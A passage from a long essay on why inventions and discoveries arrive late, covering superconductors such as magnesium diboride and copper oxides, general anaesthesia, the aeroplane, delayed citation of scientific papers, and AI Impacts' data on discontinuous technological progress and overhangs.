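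Kilns hot enough to make yttrium–barium–copper oxide are ancient, and factories were producing liquid nitrogen by the early twentieth century. The scarcest ingredient was probably pure yttrium oxide, because rare-earth elements are hard to separate and chemists had a good method only from the late 1940s. The 1950s are a reasonable earliest plausible date for the compound. The straightforward date is 1987, when laboratories in several countries were trying substitutions in the same family of compounds. The delay was more than thirty years if counted from the 1950s, but almost nothing if counted from 1987.

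### Magnesium diboride on the shelf

Magnesium diboride is a more embarrassing case because it contains only two elements and was sold commercially. Chemists had known it since the early 1950s, and some laboratories kept it on the shelf for decades for "various mundane purposes", according to Scientific American's *Low-Temperature Superconductivity Is Warming Up*. If anyone had tested it for superconductivity in the 1950s, they would have found a critical temperature of 39 K, more than double the record at the time.

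Researchers had come close to discovering superconductivity in magnesium diboride several times. Walther Meissner found superconducting compounds of boron with transition metals in the 1930s, and John Hulm and Bernd Matthias found more in Chicago in the 1950s. *New Conventional Superconductor Found with a Surprisingly High Tc* (Physics Today, 2001) gives two physicists' explanations of how Hulm and Matthias could have missed magnesium diboride. Ted Geballe, who had worked on superconductors since the 1950s, suspected that their procedures would have turned magnesium into an insulating oxide. Zachary Fisk pointed out that Matthias melted his ingredients together in an electric-arc furnace, where magnesium boils away long before boron melts.

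Canfield and Crabtree add that magnesium diboride breaks down instead of melting, so the usual way of growing crystals from a melt doesn't work. They think this problem can be overcome, since boron reacts with magnesium vapour at about 900 °C in as little as a couple of hours.

These explanations are plausible for people who made their own samples, but they don't explain why nobody tested a sample that somebody else had made. Anyone looking for superconductors who had a bottle of the powder needed no furnace, and the magnetic test would have worked on the powder as it was.

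Two chemists, Robert Swift and David White, did cool magnesium diboride far enough to superconduct. In 1957 they published a table of its specific heat, the energy needed to warm it by one degree, at temperatures above and below 40 K. A superconductor's specific heat jumps at its critical temperature, so their data could in principle have revealed the superconductivity. Canfield and Crabtree say the chemists "barely missed" it because they took rather few measurements.

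Superconductivity in magnesium diboride was also unusually hard to detect from heat capacity. The material has two groups of electrons, one of which pairs much more weakly than the other, and this makes the jump in heat capacity smaller than in a typical superconductor. To notice it, Swift and White would have needed closely spaced measurements and a reason to look near 39 K. A simple resistance measurement would have left little doubt.

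Jun Akimitsu's group in Tokyo finally discovered by accident that magnesium diboride is a superconductor. They were testing mixtures of magnesium, boron and a transition metal such as titanium, because researchers usually assumed that the transition metal would supply useful electrons. The samples superconducted better with less of the transition metal, and best with none. Akimitsu announced the result at a meeting in Sendai on 10 January 2001.

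By then, 44 years had passed since Swift and White's measurements, and a lack of technology does not explain the delay. Machines for making liquid helium had been on sale since the late 1940s, and the resistance test is even older.

### Was there too much to search?

People often defend the searchers by saying that there are too many possible materials. If 80 elements are practical to work with, they form 3,160 pairs, 82,160 triples and 1,581,580 groups of four. If laboratories around the world examined a thousand groups a year, they would finish the pairs in just over three years and the triples in 82, but the groups of four would take nearly 1,600 years.

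This is a good explanation for yttrium–barium–copper oxide, which has four elements and had not been made by any superconductivity researcher before 1987. The proportions and baking conditions matter as well as the choice of elements. In the related lanthanum compound, barium has to replace roughly 5 to 30 per cent of the lanthanum.

The number of possible compounds is a poor explanation for the delay in testing magnesium diboride. Covering all 3,160 pairs of elements between 1953 and 2001 would have meant testing only about 66 pairs a year. Many pairs form several compounds, but even at five compounds each, all the world's laboratories together would have needed to run only about one and a half tests per working day.

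The defence doesn't work for the Moscow samples either. They had four elements, but chemists had already picked those elements out of the 1.6 million possible groups and made the compound. Researchers only had to cool it, so the relevant number is how many existing materials nobody had tested. If there were 25,000, one laboratory testing ten a day, or 2,500 a year, would have finished in a decade. Ginzburg concluded that researchers should test every newly made material for superconductivity, and he called this conclusion trivial.

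The size of the search also depends on what the searchers believe. Somebody who expects the answer to be an oxide has only three other elements to choose, which leaves 79,079 groups of four, and expecting a copper oxide reduces that to 3,003, fewer than the number of possible pairs of elements. After Bednorz and Müller's discovery, Chu could narrow the search further by replacing lanthanum and barium with chemically similar elements. There are 17 rare-earth elements, including yttrium and lanthanum, and three obvious partners (calcium, strontium and barium), which makes 51 combinations. Many of these would have worked, since almost any rare earth can replace yttrium with little change in the critical temperature.

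So one success narrowed the search from more than a million groups to a few dozen. Before 1986 nobody could have justified trying those few dozen first, and that seems to me the most the size of the search can explain.

### Rules of thumb

Researchers relied on rules of thumb to decide what to test. The best known came from Matthias, who noticed in the 1950s that critical temperatures tend to be highest in materials that average just under five or just under seven outer electrons per atom. Niobium has five and tin has four, so Nb₃Sn averages (3 × 5 + 4)/4 = 4.75. V₃Si and Nb₃Ge have the same average, so three of the records in the table fit the rule.

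In magnesium diboride, magnesium contributes two outer electrons and each boron atom contributes three. The average is (2 + 2 × 3)/3, or about 2.7 per atom. This is far from either peak in Matthias's rule, so anyone who followed the rule would have tested the compound last.

Physicists later condensed Bernd Matthias's advice into a half-joking list of rules: look for cubic crystals with plenty of available electrons, and avoid oxygen, magnetism, insulators and theorists. The copper oxides break nearly all of these rules. They contain oxygen, their crystals are layered, and lanthanum copper oxide is close to being both a magnet and an insulator. Lederer (2020), in *A Case Study of a Scientific Blunder*, recalls that scores of experiments had shown that magnetic impurities harm superconductivity, and that no well-read physicist would have expected to find it in such a material.

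The rules summarised real experience and helped people find the superconductors that engineers still use most. But if nearly everybody tests transition-metal alloys, nearly every record will be a transition-metal alloy, and the rules will look better supported each time. Searchers could have guarded against this by spending, say, a tenth of their time on materials that went against the rules. They had some evidence of where to start, because oxides that superconduct at 13 K had been in the literature since the mid-1970s.

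Theory did not help much either. Some theorists argued that no material could superconduct above the temperatures already reached, because the stronger attraction needed to pair electrons would make the crystal unstable. Ginzburg's colleague David Kirzhnits showed that the usual stability condition was mistaken, and the group concluded that critical temperatures of up to about 300 K were conceivable. Few people acted on this. By 1984 Ginzburg was complaining that the subject was unfashionable, and Lederer recalls a Nobel laureate calling superconductivity a "dead" topic.

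The 1957 theory of superconductivity was correct for magnesium diboride, but people had applied it selectively. The compound's critical temperature is high because one particular vibration of the boron atoms interacts very strongly with some of the electrons. It has few available electrons, and its vibrations are not much more energetic than those of similar compounds with far lower critical temperatures. Groups in Washington, Davis and Stuttgart had calculated its electronic structure within three months of Akimitsu's announcement, so similar calculations must have been possible some years before, but nobody had thought the compound worth the trouble.

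The discovery of the copper oxides probably lengthened the delay. After 1986 researchers associated high critical temperatures with complicated materials of four or more elements, so a two-element powder from the 1950s looked even less promising.

### Niobium–tin and the strong magnet

Researchers can also test a superconductor and still miss the property that makes it valuable. In 1913, Kamerlingh Onnes hoped to build 10-tesla superconducting magnets, with several times the maximum field of an iron magnet. He soon found that a field of only about 0.05 tesla destroyed superconductivity in his pure metals, and he gave up the plan.

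Lev Shubnikov showed in Kharkov in the 1930s that alloys can remain superconducting in much stronger magnetic fields than pure metals can. Larbalestier and Canfield (2011), in *Superconductivity at 100*, think his results, together with earlier Dutch work on lead–bismuth alloys, could have led to superconducting magnets before the Second World War. Other physicists overlooked or ignored this work. The Soviet authorities arrested Shubnikov in 1937 on a charge of espionage and shot him.

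Niobium–tin had been known to superconduct for six years when a group at Bell Labs tested a crude wire of it in an 8.8-tesla magnet in late 1960. To everyone's surprise, the wire carried more than 100,000 amperes per square centimetre. Companies were soon selling superconducting magnets, and related magnets are now used in medical scanners and the Large Hadron Collider. Strong test magnets were rare and expensive, which may explain part of the delay, but Larbalestier and Canfield attribute it mainly to the view that superconductivity was a scientific curiosity.

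### Searching since 1987

Nickel oxides, which Bednorz and Müller gave up on, later turned out to include superconductors. Ganguli, Nagarajan and colleagues (1989) tested several layered ones and saw a magnetic change near 20 K that resembled the onset of superconductivity, but the resistance did not drop. In 2019 Harold Hwang's group at Stanford reported superconductivity at up to 15 K in a thin film of a nickel oxide after chemically removing some of its oxygen. In 2023 a Chinese team found signs of superconductivity near 80 K in La₃Ni₂O₇ at more than 100,000 atmospheres, and by early 2025 two groups had made thin films of closely related compounds that superconducted above 40 K without that pressure.

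Chemists had been making La₃Ni₂O₇ since at least the 1990s, so it is another material that people made long before they tested it properly. But this test was much harder. An ordinary sample would have shown no superconductivity in the standard four-contact measurement, so researchers had to squeeze the material, either in a press with diamond tips or by growing it as a film on a crystal that compresses it.

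Computers can now do part of the screening. The best results from this screening so far are for hydrogen-rich compounds, which theorists predicted would superconduct at high temperatures under very high pressure. Experimenters confirmed this for hydrogen sulphide at 203 K in 2015, and for a lanthanum hydride at about 250 K a few years later. Both need more than a million atmospheres of pressure, so neither is practical.

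Machine learning lets researchers screen many more candidates. In work first released in 2023, Tiago Cerqueira, Antonio Sanna and Miguel Marques trained a model on about 7,000 calculations of how strongly electrons interact with vibrations. They used it to sort through about 200,000 metallic compounds, then ran full calculations on the best ones and predicted that 541 have transition temperatures above 10 K. Confirming each prediction requires making the compound and cooling it.

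Fewer groups have made and tested the materials their models suggested. In a project led by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, also published in 2023, researchers did this and fed the results back into the model. After four rounds, they had found one new superconductor, made from zirconium, indium and nickel, and rediscovered five that were missing from the model's training data. They also more than doubled their success rate. This is useful progress in deciding what to test, though none of these materials rivals magnesium diboride.

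A screen based on the 1957 theory would probably have picked out magnesium diboride, because it calculates V, the strength of the attraction between electrons, for every compound instead of assuming that transition metals are best. The screen would be much less reliable for copper oxides, since physicists still don't agree on why those materials superconduct. A model that learns only from known superconductors is limited by its examples. If they had all come from before 1986, it would probably have learned something like Matthias's rules.

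### From a pellet to a wire

In 1987 many people expected superconducting power lines and motors within a few years. But copper oxide superconductors are brittle ceramics, and the boundaries between their crystal grains block the current, so a wire of packed powder carries little. In 2002, Raveau and Michel's *Les supraconducteurs à haute température critique* still described the applications as promising. In 2011, Larbalestier and Canfield counted copper oxides among the materials moving from research to industry.

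Manufacturers got round the problem by growing a thin film of the oxide on a metal tape, with its grains lined up. In 2021 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems used 267 kilometres of this tape in a large test magnet for fusion research, which reached 20 tesla. That was 34 years after yttrium–barium–copper oxide was first made, a gap slightly longer than the delay before anyone made the material. Garisto's 2023 statement that copper oxides had proved unsuitable for commercial and industrial use is too pessimistic.

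Researchers turned magnesium diboride into wire much faster. Its grain boundaries let current through, and the Iowa State group had made dense superconducting wire by April 2001, three months after Akimitsu's announcement. Canfield and Crabtree wonder how different the world would be if somebody had discovered its superconductivity in 1960, before engineers settled on niobium alloys. It would have been cheaper to cool, but in its pure form it tolerates less than half the magnetic field that niobium–tin does. Engineers would probably still have needed niobium for the strongest magnets, at least until somebody learned to improve magnesium diboride by adding carbon.

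## How common long delays are

The one-time pad and magnesium diboride are well known because they came late, so they can't show how often inventions come late. Measuring that requires estimating the delay for each invention in a set chosen for other reasons, as Brian Potter did in May 2026 in his newsletter, Construction Physics.

### Potter's survey

Potter asked Claude Opus 4.7, an AI model made by Anthropic, how much earlier a skilled team could have built each of 190 inventions if it had five years and could not rely on any new science. The answers cover 166 of the inventions and give an earliest plausible date and a straightforward date for each.

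Of those 166 inventions, 64 per cent appeared within 50 years of their earliest plausible date, and 90 per cent within 50 years of their straightforward date. Thirty inventions, or 18 per cent, had gaps of more than a century. Those gaps must be measured from the earliest plausible date, since only about 17 inventions appeared more than 50 years after their straightforward date.

Alex Tabarrok called the result reassuring in his Marginal Revolution post, which is fair if a fifty-year delay counts as short. By that standard, even the electronic computer had a short delay, although it came 38 years after the vacuum tube. More than a third of the inventions could have come over fifty years sooner, given a good team and some luck.

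Of the 30 inventions with gaps above a century, 29 date from before 1900. Inventors may have become faster as the number of engineers and laboratories grew. But newer inventions also tend to have newer ingredients, which limits how late they can be. A machine built in 1950 that needs vacuum tubes can't be more than 43 years late.

Differences between fields probably have a similar cause. Nineteenth-century electrical inventions could hardly be a hundred years late, because Volta announced the battery only in 1800. The inventions Tabarrok picks out as the most delayed are the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete, followed by the Jacquard loom and canning. They come from medicine, building, weaving and food, where people had been working with much the same materials for centuries. For example, René Laennec's first stethoscope, in 1816, was a rolled-up sheaf of paper.

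Tabarrok asks whether the late inventions have something in common but doesn't offer an answer. Perhaps several were easy to try, but it was hard to predict whether they would work. Nicolas Appert published his method of preserving food in sealed, boiled jars in 1810, about half a century before Louis Pasteur's work explained why the food kept. Nobody could have predicted from the theory of the day that the method would work, so someone had to test it.

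### The aeroplane, a short delay

The aeroplane is a clear example of a short delay. Engines became light enough for flight around 1880, but a team would still have needed several years to build an aircraft around one, so the earliest plausible date for the aeroplane is the late 1880s.

The history fits this fairly well. In 1890 Clément Ader's steam-powered machine left the ground near Paris for about fifty metres, so enough power was available, but Ader had no good way to control the machine. The Wright brothers solved the control problem with gliders and chose their wing shapes by testing small models in a wind tunnel. Both methods were possible by the 1880s, since gliders need only wood, cloth and wire, and Francis Wenham had built a wind tunnel in 1871. The Wrights took about four years, from 1899 to 1903, so an equally good team starting in the mid-1880s might have flown before 1890.

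That "might" depends a great deal on the quality of the team. Samuel Langley had government money and a better engine than the Wrights had, yet his full-sized machine fell into the Potomac twice in late 1903. Alberto Santos-Dumont flew in Paris in 1906. Several teams were therefore close in the early 1900s, so the aeroplane arrived at about the straightforward date and roughly fifteen years after the earlier one.

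### General anaesthesia, a long one

Ether is the main reason to think that general anaesthesia came late. Valerius Cordus prepared it in 1540 by distilling sulphuric acid with fortified wine, according to *Ether in the developing world*, and doctors later used it safely for more than a hundred years. They needed little more than a bottle and a cloth to give it. But the Georgia doctor Crawford Long did not operate with it until 1842, and he published his findings later, according to Distillations, the Science History Institute's magazine. William Morton made it famous with a demonstration at Massachusetts General Hospital in 1846.

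Surgeons already had a reason to look for an anaesthetic, and were trying alcohol, opiates and ice on patients who screamed through amputations. Several people came very close to finding one. Humphry Davy noticed that nitrous oxide relieved his toothache, and wrote in 1800 that it "may probably be used with advantage during surgical operations", though the sentence is on page 556 of a vast book (Wright, 2015). In the 1820s Henry Hickman operated on animals made unconscious with carbon dioxide. American students inhaled ether for fun at "ether frolics". According to *The Long Fox Memorial Lecture*, Morrill Wyman and others tested ether at the same Boston hospital in 1836, ten years before Morton.

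Historians have offered good reasons why nobody followed up Davy's suggestion. A Reviews in History review of Stephanie Snow's history of anaesthesia describes early experiments that ended when the experimenter's face turned purple and his friends thought he was having a stroke. According to the review, nitrous oxide was also the wrong drug for anything beyond pulling a few teeth or lancing an abscess. The dentist Horace Wells discovered this in January 1845, when his patient moved and groaned in front of an audience of doctors. The gas was also hard to transport until portable cylinders of it became available in 1870.

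None of this applies to ether, which is a liquid and strong enough for an amputation. Some historians suggest that attitudes to pain had to change first, and Wright mentions the Romantic movement as a possible influence. That may help explain why so many people tried to prevent pain during surgery in the 1840s, but some surgeons and patients in the previous three centuries must have wanted operations to hurt less.

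A more plausible missing part is the practice of breathing gases as medicine, which researchers began to study seriously only in the 1790s. Counting from then would cut the delay from about 300 years to about 45. But the practice is an idea, which doesn't count as an ingredient when we date feasibility, and a team in 1540 could have tried ether vapour on a dog in an afternoon.

An earlier operation in Japan makes the end date less clear. On 13 October 1804 the surgeon Seishu Hanaoka removed a breast tumour from a woman he had put to sleep with a drink made from six plants, including datura and aconite, according to the Japanese Society of Anesthesiologists' *History of anesthesia in Japan*. He knew of a similar drug that the Chinese surgeon Hua Tuo had used some 1,600 years before. The American College of Surgeons' *history of anesthesia begins with ancient herbal mixtures* reports that Hanaoka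 tested doses on his wife and mother, though Matsuki (2005) warns that he left no detailed records and much about how he developed the drug is unknown.

Counting Hanaoka as the inventor takes 38 years off the delay for ether. But the plants he used were available long before ether was, so the earliest plausible date for his kind of anaesthesia is also much earlier. If the traditional accounts of how well Hua Tuo's drug worked are accurate, general anaesthesia was not late at all, but most of the world never heard of it.

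### How good are the answers?

Potter checked the model's answers for 20 inventions and found that 97 per cent of the verifiable claims were accurate. He also posted the full prompt and output for every invention on GitHub, so anyone can check the rest.

The individual facts are 97 per cent accurate, but the dates estimated from them are less reliable. If a date depends on ten claims, each with an independent 3 per cent chance of being wrong, there is about a 26 per cent chance that at least one is wrong (1 − 0.97^10). Most such errors will be harmless, but a wrong date for the newest part changes the estimate.

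Checking the claims in an answer also can't show what the answer leaves out. Crawford's account of the draisine's materials was accurate but omitted its brass bearings. A more useful test would be to have historians of each technology estimate the dates without seeing the model's estimates, then compare the two sets.

### Which way the errors push

Potter set aside discoveries made by chance, which probably makes delays look rarer than they are. An accident that needs only old materials could have happened at almost any time, so accidental discoveries, such as that of magnesium diboride, are likely to include long waits. But the effect on this list is limited, because only 24 of the 190 inventions lack dates. If all 24 had gaps of more than a century, the share with such gaps would rise from 18 to 28 per cent, and the share with an earliest plausible date within 50 years would fall from 64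 to 56 per cent.

The survey, however, counts from when a team could have made a working example, which lengthens the delays. By Crawford's standard, which starts the count only at a practical product, some of Potter's long delays would be much shorter.

Hindsight can bias the estimated delay in either direction. The model has information about how each invention works, and so in effect does its imaginary team, which has been told what to build. A surgeon in 1540 who was told to find a vapour that makes patients sleep through an operation would already have had the most important idea. This makes inventions seem possible earlier than they were, so the estimated delay is too long. But the model was also trained on history books, and if it copies historians who start counting when too recent an ingredient became available, its estimate will be too short.

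The most serious problem with the list, and with Potter's count of multiple inventions, is that it leaves out everything nobody has made yet. To see how much this could matter, suppose that inventions become feasible at a steady rate over 200 years, and that each then has a 1 per cent chance per year of being made. The average wait is 100 years, and only 39 per cent of inventions arrive within 50 years of becoming feasible. A historian who lists every invention made by the end of the 200 years will include about 57 per cent of the feasible ones, and their average delay will be only 48 years. Of those on the list, 61 per cent took 50 years or less, close to Potter's 64 per cent, and 12 per cent took more than a century, compared with his 18 per cent.

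So figures much like Potter's could arise if 43 per cent of feasible inventions are still unmade. They could also arise if almost none are and the delays on the list are the only ones there are. The frequency of multiple invention shows that many delays are short, but neither that nor the survey shows how many feasible inventions remain unmade. Potter's percentages describe how late successful inventions were. The chance that a feasible invention will be made within fifty years is lower than they suggest, by an unknown amount.

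### Papers that nobody read

Scientific papers offer a much larger sample, with a firm date for each idea. Bibliometricians, who study patterns of citation, call a paper a *sleeping beauty* if it goes unnoticed for years and then becomes popular. The delay here is between publishing an idea and using it, as with Frank Miller's codebook, not between the idea becoming possible and someone thinking of it.

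Glänzel and Garfield (2004), in *The Myth of Delayed Recognition*, followed about 450,000 papers from 1980. They looked for papers that others rarely cited in the first five years but cited heavily over the next fifteen, meaning at least 50 times or ten times the journal's norm. They found 60, or 1.3 in every 10,000, and concluded that scientists notice nearly all significant work within three to five years. (Garfield's own 1980 paper on delayed recognition was itself recognised late, as *Forsaking your own* (2025) describes.)

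Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, avoided fixed cut-offs of this kind. For each paper, they drew a straight line from its citations in the year of publication, c₀, to its citations in its best year, c_m, which came t_m years later. Their *beauty coefficient* adds up how far the paper fell below that line in each year t:

B = Σ (ℓ_t − c_t) / max(1, c_t), for t = 0 to t_m, where ℓ_t = c₀ + (c_m − c₀)t/t_m.

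Here c_t is the number of citations in year t. A paper whose citations grow steadily scores zero. A paper with no citations until the tenth year after publication, when it gets 20, scores 90. If those 20 citations come in the fiftieth year instead, it scores 490.

Ke and colleagues computed this score for 22 million papers and found a smooth range from slight delays to extreme ones, with no gap separating sleeping beauties from ordinary papers. Chance alone did not explain the long delays. When the researchers randomly shuffled citations among physics papers, no paper scored above 30, whereas one paper scored 1,722 with its actual citations.

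*New Directions in Science Emerge from Disconnection and Discord* (2021) notes that the top 0.1 per cent of papers by this measure show clear delays, and treats this as ten times Glänzel and Garfield's estimate. But the 0.1 per cent cut-off is arbitrary, because the measure varies continuously. Since most papers are never important, it is more useful to ask how many important papers were recognised late. In *Delayed Recognition of Novel Ideas* (2025), Tao, Liu and colleagues examined 733,648 physics papers and found significant delays for 33 per cent of the highly cited ones. That figure contradicts their conclusion that "most" high-impact research is recognised late, but it is still far higher than 1.3 in 10,000. Of the highly delayed papers, 59 per cent combined earlier work in unusual ways, compared with 38 per cent of those recognised at once.

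Many of these papers were probably ahead of their time rather than overlooked. A 1958 recipe for graphite oxide was little cited until about 2007, shortly after physicists isolated graphene, which can conveniently be made from graphite oxide. Citations of Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what became principal component analysis, a way of summarising many measurements with a few numbers, rose sharply around 2002, when researchers had cheap computers and plenty of data. By contrast, the Wilson interval, a better way to state the uncertainty in a percentage, needed no such advance because it can be calculated by hand, yet citations of the 1927 paper that introduced it rose sharply only around 1999.

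The division of knowledge between fields seems to matter here too. About 80 per cent of the thousand most delayed papers received at least three quarters of their citations from outside their own field.

*Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* (Zhao, Korobskiy and Chacko, 2020) comes closest to measuring how long known ideas go uncombined. The researchers examined pairs of papers, reasoning that authors who cite two papers together are often combining their ideas. Of 51,613 pairs that eventually became popular, 1,196 (2.3 per cent) had spent at least ten years with hardly anyone citing them together. For these pairs, the average wait was 15 years and the longest was 38. Most of the individual papers were not sleeping beauties, meaning papers that are rarely cited for years and then become popular, so people knew the ideas but seldom combined them. One of the delayed pairs, from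 1971 and 1974, was about gallium nitride, the material later used in blue LEDs.

This figure is probably too low. Zhao and colleagues started with pairs of papers that authors had cited together at least once between 1985 and 1995, so they could not include a pair first cited together in 2005.

### How long people have been watching

Papers also show that a delay's measured length depends on the length of the record. *Large-scale analysis of delayed recognition using sleeping beauty and the prince* sorted its cases into five-year groups and found average sleeps ranging from 16.0 to 27.9 years, about half the length of the data. A record twice as long would probably have produced a longer average sleep.

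The same effect can make delays seem to be getting shorter. Van Raan (2016), in *Sleeping Beauties Cited in Patents*, measured how long inventors took to cite neglected papers. For physics papers from 1980–82 the average was 17 years, and across physics, chemistry and engineering the average fell by about five years over the next decade or so of papers. He suggested that people were finding useful work sooner. But his patent data ended around 2013, so a paper from 1981 could show a lag of up to 32 years, while one from 1993 could show at most 20. The fall may be partly or wholly due to this cutoff. Potter's survey could be misread in the same way, because an invention that became possible recently but has a long delay may not exist yet.

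Percentages for papers are also an unreliable guide to inventions, because scientists and inventors evidently overlook different things. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) ranked about 850,000 papers by how late other papers cited them and again by how late patents did. Only 5 per cent of the papers with the most delayed patent citations were also among those with the most delayed citations from other papers.

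### What would settle the question

More case histories would not settle how common long delays are, because they would leave out inventions that nobody has made yet. Researchers would have to start with the technical ingredients available at a given time. They could pick a year, list combinations of them that looked both feasible and useful, and try to build a random sample. If 10 out of 100 worked, the Wilson interval would put the true share between about 6 and 17 per cent. It would be cheaper to take a random sample of compounds that chemists have already made and test them for one property, such as superconductivity.

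The list would still miss combinations that nobody thought to include. But it would at least let researchers count failures to invent, and later researchers could check every ten years which combinations had been made.

To guard against hindsight, engineers could train a language model only on texts written before 1880, then ask it what a skilled team could build in the next five years. If the model described a workable aeroplane without any hint that one was possible, that would be good evidence that the aeroplane became possible early. If it did so only when given the Wrights' design, the idea was harder to find than the list of parts suggests.

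## Whether a late arrival brings a sudden jump

A forecaster also needs to know what happens when a long delay ends. A late technology might start out weak and improve slowly, as it would have if somebody had invented it earlier. Or it might be powerful from the start, because its other ingredients kept improving while one was missing.

Suppose a program needs a fast computer and a clever method, and computers double in speed every two years. If somebody finds the method as soon as computers are barely fast enough to run it, the program gets faster gradually. If somebody finds it twenty years later, the first version runs 2^10, or 1,024, times as fast as it would have at the start. Shulman and Sandberg's argument about late AI software has this form.

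The argument works only if some other ingredient improves during the wait. Pencil and paper were no better for making one-time pads in 1917 than in 1882, so that delay did not make the jump any larger. A delay can even make a jump smaller. Magnesium diboride superconducts at temperatures up to 39 K. In the mid-1950s, finding this would have raised the record by as much as about sixty years of progress at the average rate since 1911. By the time Akimitsu's group tested it in 2001, the record was already 133 K, so the discovery did not change it.

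### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which Katja Grace and colleagues extended until 2020, covers 38 trends from about 21 areas of technology, including ship size, explosives and chess programs. For each new record, the researchers asked how long the old rate of progress would have taken to reach it. In their example, a measure stands at 600 units and has been rising by two a year, and five years later a new development takes it to 800. That rise would have taken a hundred years at the old rate, so the development came 95 years early.

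They found 88 jumps worth more than ten years of progress, from 63 events. They called a jump large if it was worth at least a hundred years, and robust if it was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend. Thirty-nine jumps were large, but only 14 of those were also robust, and those 14 came from ten events. Twelve of the 38 trends (32 per cent) had at least one large, robust jump.

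The 32 per cent is too high for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends that they thought might contain large jumps, and they call it an upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities* starts from a broader list of 50 technologies, 12 of which had big jumps. Its author guesses that a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' test, which would leave 4 in 50, or 8 per cent, and thinks even that may be too high.

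The size of a jump also depends on the curve used to extend the old trend. Isambard Kingdom Brunel's giant steamship, the *Great Eastern*, was about 400 years early if ship size was following a straight line or an exponential curve. But the size of British warships at the time followed something closer to a hyperbola, which gets steeper much faster. Against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early.

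### From 23 K to 93 K

Superconductors are among the ten events. Between 1911 and 1973, the highest known critical temperature rose from 4.15 K to 23.3 K, or about 0.31 K a year. At that rate, getting from 23.3 K to 93 K would have taken about 226 more years, but it took 14.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* gives the yttrium compound of 1987 a smaller jump, of 140 years, because it compares each record with the one just before it. The lanthanum–barium–copper oxide of 1986 had already reached 35 K, which counts as a separate jump of 26 years and raises the average rate since 1911 to 0.41 K a year. At that rate, the yttrium compound's further 58 K would have taken about 141 years, 140 more than it did.

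In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) sees this as a case where a new technology brought a new rate of progress more than a single jump. AI Impacts puts the rate after the discovery at 5.7 K a year. Grace noticed the same pattern in other trends. The rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. If the pattern holds, forecasters could treat a jump as a warning of more fast progress, but Grace calls it a quick observation that needs checking.

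The fast progress in superconductors soon ended. The record temperature at ordinary pressure reached 133 K in 1993 and stood for more than thirty years, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Superconducting temperature record set at ordinary pressures*. James (2026) reports in *Research Team Breaks 33-Year Ambient Pressure Superconductivity Record* that physicists in Houston have now raised it to 151 K. If the record had kept rising by 5.7 K a year after 1993, it would now be about 320 K, well above room temperature.

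The jump also probably didn't come from progress that had built up during the wait. A compound's critical temperature doesn't improve with time, so a chemist who had made the yttrium compound in 1973 would have measured the same 93 K, and the jump would have been at least as big. Superconductors are therefore good evidence that a new idea can bring a sudden advance, but poor evidence that waiting makes the advance larger.

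### The last obstacle

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic is a better example of stored progress. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909, so it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships if it could have crossed the ocean. But the crossing was about 1,600 miles, and early aeroplanes flew a few hundred feet.

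Designers made aeroplanes faster for sixteen years, but this had no effect on the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until an aeroplane could fly far enough. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the crossing in 1919, they went about four times as fast as the best liner, so the record rose in a single day after years of improvements in aeroplane speed.

The intercontinental missile is a more extreme case. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown stone, so it can go far only if it goes fast. Crossing the Atlantic takes about 7,000 knots, and in 1957 the fastest aeroplanes that could make the crossing were far slower. The first missile with enough range was therefore bound to break the record for the fastest crossing by a huge margin. Grace points out that somebody who had watched rocket speeds rising could have predicted this. The Atlantic record alone did not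 show that progress.

Range was the last obstacle in both cases. Once engineers had overcome it, they could use all the speed they already had. If there had been another obstacle, performance would have risen only as far as that one allowed. This may be why some famous arrivals produced little or no jump, as AI Impacts' figures show:

| Event | Measure | Years ahead of the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Eli Whitney's cotton gin, 1793 | Cotton cleaned per person per day | 10–25 |
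| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | 351 |
| Penicillin, 1940s | US deaths from syphilis | Under 10 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | About 500 |
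| AlexNet (image-recognition program), 2012 | Share of images labelled wrongly | Under 10 |

American cotton production was growing as fast before Whitney's gin as after it, and people went on using other kinds of gin for at least sixty years. Penicillin seems to have been little more effective against syphilis than the previous drug, though much less unpleasant to take. In both cases, a fairly good alternative already existed.

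Even the telegraph's enormous jump made little practical difference at first. The cable of 1858 took 16 hours to carry a message of 98 words, so a ship was quicker for anything over about 1,400 words. The cable failed after about a month, and the next working one came eight years later. The one-time pad and Bitcoin also faced obstacles after someone had thought of them. Clerks had to make and deliver the pad's keys, and Bitcoin needed people who would accept the coins.

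Nuclear weapons show that a jump can happen without a long delay. Physicists had only just discovered fission, and the United States spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars building the bomb. A commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* argues that people give the physics too much credit for the suddenness, since making enough uranium and plutonium was part of the technical achievement. Another commenter rejects this as an attempt to explain away an obvious discontinuity. In either case, little of the necessary technology had gone unused, so a forecaster can't infer an overhang from a jump.

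Jumps were also more common in measures that mattered less. Grace counted an average of 4.6 jumps per trend for features of products, such as a ship's size, and 0.7 for everything else. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners apparently never filled its holds, and it ran at a loss for years. We should therefore expect fewer sudden jumps in AI's usefulness than in its score on a single test.

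### Interruptions from outside

Governments could also create an overhang by halting AI research while chips kept improving. In a 2023 study published by AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger looked for precedents in the data on discontinuities and in a database with 135 entries, most of them recording a technology's cost and output over time. He looked for steady growth, a halt with an outside cause, and then rapid growth back to the old trend.

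The nearest example of a sudden jump was the land speed record. Drivers raised it steadily until 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work. Nobody set a new record until 1947, and substantial progress resumed only in 1963. Engineers had by then developed the jet engine for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and the record rose very rapidly over the next two years.

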